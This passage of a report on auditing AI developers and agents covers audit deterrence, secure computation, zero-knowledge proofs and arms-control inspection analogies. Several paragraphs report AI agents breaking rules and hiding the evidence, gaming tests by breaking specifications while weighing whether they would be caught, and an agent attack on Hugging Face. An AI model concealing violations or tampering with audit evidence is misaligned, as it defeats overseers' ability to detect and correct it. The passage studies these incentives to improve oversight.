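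This makes audit results hard to interpret. Suppose a provider audits 10% of its agents, 100 agents break a rule, and the evidence survives in 80% of cases. The provider catches eight on average. It then doubles the audit rate, which deters 40 agents. The other 60 hide their violations better, so the evidence survives in only 40% of cases, and the provider catches 4.8 on average. If it divides these figures by the audit rate, it will estimate that violations fell by 70%, from 80 to 24, when they actually fell by 40%, from 100 to 60.

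Gans and Holden find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent in their model under three conditions:

- Evidence of a violation survives attempts to conceal it.
- The agent can't learn whether it will face an audit before it acts.
- The provider can build strong enough penalties into the agent's objective.

*Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) also cites the paper for the second condition. If an agent can easily erase all the evidence, larger penalties can't guarantee detection. The provider then has to make concealment harder, reduce the benefit of violations, or reward agents for stopping or disclosing a problem. Gans and Holden give the example of an unsolvable task. If an agent gets credit only for finishing it, and the worst consequence of cheating is losing that credit, an unauthorised attempt is more attractive than giving up.

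Gans and Holden derived these predictions from theory and didn't test them on real systems. A model in *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) gives a similar result for the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In that model, a more credible check on where an agent got its answers strengthens the incentive to tamper with the evidence. The paper adds that this isn't an argument against auditing.

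Some experimental evidence suggests that AI agents don't respond to audits as these models assume. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) studied agents that could pass tests by breaking the specification they were supposed to follow. In the registered experiment, a threat of review deterred only one of the models, while a sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in all of them. About a third of the cheating agents had considered whether they would be caught. Stating a rule clearly may therefore prevent more cheating by AI agents than threatening them with review.

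Companies probably fit the theory better. *Audit Evasion* describes the Quaker Pet Group, which falsified order forms to claim that it bought from a Walmart-certified factory instead of paying more for a supplier that complied. A developer that writes its own logs faces the same choice under audit. The first two conditions are further reasons to collect hashes of the records during the work and draw the sample only afterwards. The third is harder to meet, for the same reasons that limit fines in the inspection game.

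Rewards could encourage developers to disclose problems too. The US Environmental Protection Agency typically reduces penalties for companies that voluntarily report hazardous incidents. A regulator could offer the same reduction to a developer that discovers halfway through a run that it will exceed a limit. If the penalty for reporting the problem were as high as the penalty for getting caught, the developer would do better to finish the run and hide the violation.

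### Checking totals without revealing secrets

To verify a total, a regulator may need records of every large job, including the lawful ones. Those records reveal when a company runs experiments, how many customers it has and what it may release next. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accepts that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential, but argues that outside auditors need deep but secure access to them.

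Publishing only totals can still expose sensitive information. War on the Rocks points out that a series of totals can reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and that outage patterns can show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine this information with satellite images, job advertisements and power use. It could also store the data and analyse them years later with better AI.

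Secure computation lets several parties calculate a result from their private data without revealing the data to each other. Suppose the ten-job developer used three cloud providers, which have already matched the accounts to one customer. In units of $10^{24}$ FLOP, provider A supplied 48, and providers B and C supplied 36 each. The providers agree to keep only the last three digits of any sum. Each provider splits its figure into three random pieces that add up to it under this rule, keeps one piece, and sends one to each of the others.

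| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Sum (last three digits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's figure | 613 | 270 | 165 | 48 |
| B's figure | 402 | 951 | 683 | 36 |
| C's figure | 87 | 514 | 435 | 36 |
| Sum (last three digits) | 102 | 735 | 283 | 120 |

Each provider adds up the pieces it holds and publishes only that sum. The three published numbers give 120, or $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which is over the limit. The pieces a provider receives look like random numbers, so they reveal nothing about another provider's figure. Two providers could still work out the third's figure together by subtracting both of their own from the total. More elaborate methods avoid this by revealing only whether the total exceeds 100.

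A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could publish hashes of all its ledger entries, then prove that the hidden entries add up to less than the limit. It could in principle also prove that a certain dataset and program produced a certain model, though a proof covering every operation of a frontier training run would take many times as much computing as the run itself.

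Both methods guarantee only that the calculation was correct for the data entered. If the developer records a prohibited job as customer service, the proof will be valid even though the ledger is false. If the developer leaves out 3,000 chips, no calculation on the remaining entries can reveal them. Cryptography can protect the secrets in declared work, but the verifier still needs chip counts, power readings, inspections or informants to find undeclared work.

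Even yes-or-no answers can leak information. A rival who could choose the limit each time could narrow a total to a thousandth of its possible range with ten answers. The parties should therefore agree on the questions in advance. Baker and colleagues would start with tests that return only a yes or no and allow more detailed answers if a suspicion persists. They also note that some rules take much less data to verify than others. To enforce a cap on how many chips a country owns, the verifier has to look for undeclared clusters but doesn't need to know what any of the chips are doing.

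A pilot in August 2026 tried to protect both sides of an audit. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini with questions that Google couldn't see, while Google kept the model's weights hidden from AVERI. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the set-up relied on hardware that confirmed which code was running. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers, and nobody published a safety score. AVERI still had to trust Google for part of the process. An auditor invited by the company may accept that, but rival governments would find it much harder to accept.

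### How many inspections are enough

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban would have needed on-site inspections. As War on the Rocks recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. Inspections provided reassurance but also opportunities to spy.

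Neither number of inspections, three or seven, came from seismology. Suppose 100 tremors a year were ambiguous and five of them were secret tests. Inspecting three at random would find at least one test 14% of the time, and inspecting seven would raise that to 31%. (Inspectors who chose the most suspicious tremors would do better.) In the simple inspection game, three inspections would deter a government if its loss from getting caught were about six times its gain from cheating. Seven would deter it if the loss were a little more than twice the gain. These calculations show how much four more inspections would help, but not whether a 69% chance of missing every test is tolerable, or how much espionage a government should accept to reduce that chance from 86% to 69%.

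War on the Rocks argues that a US-China agreement to declare large training runs would involve the same kind of judgement. More monitoring would expose more secrets, while limiting monitoring would leave doubts that domestic opponents could use to demand more of it. Better AI could worsen the problem, because software that is better at detecting a prohibited run is also better at extracting secrets from the monitoring data.

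The two governments never agreed on a number in 1963. They also disagreed about other things, including inspection procedures, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. Negotiators on AI could similarly limit only training runs too large to hide from outside monitoring, leaving out smaller ones whose verification would require inspectors inside each other's data centres.
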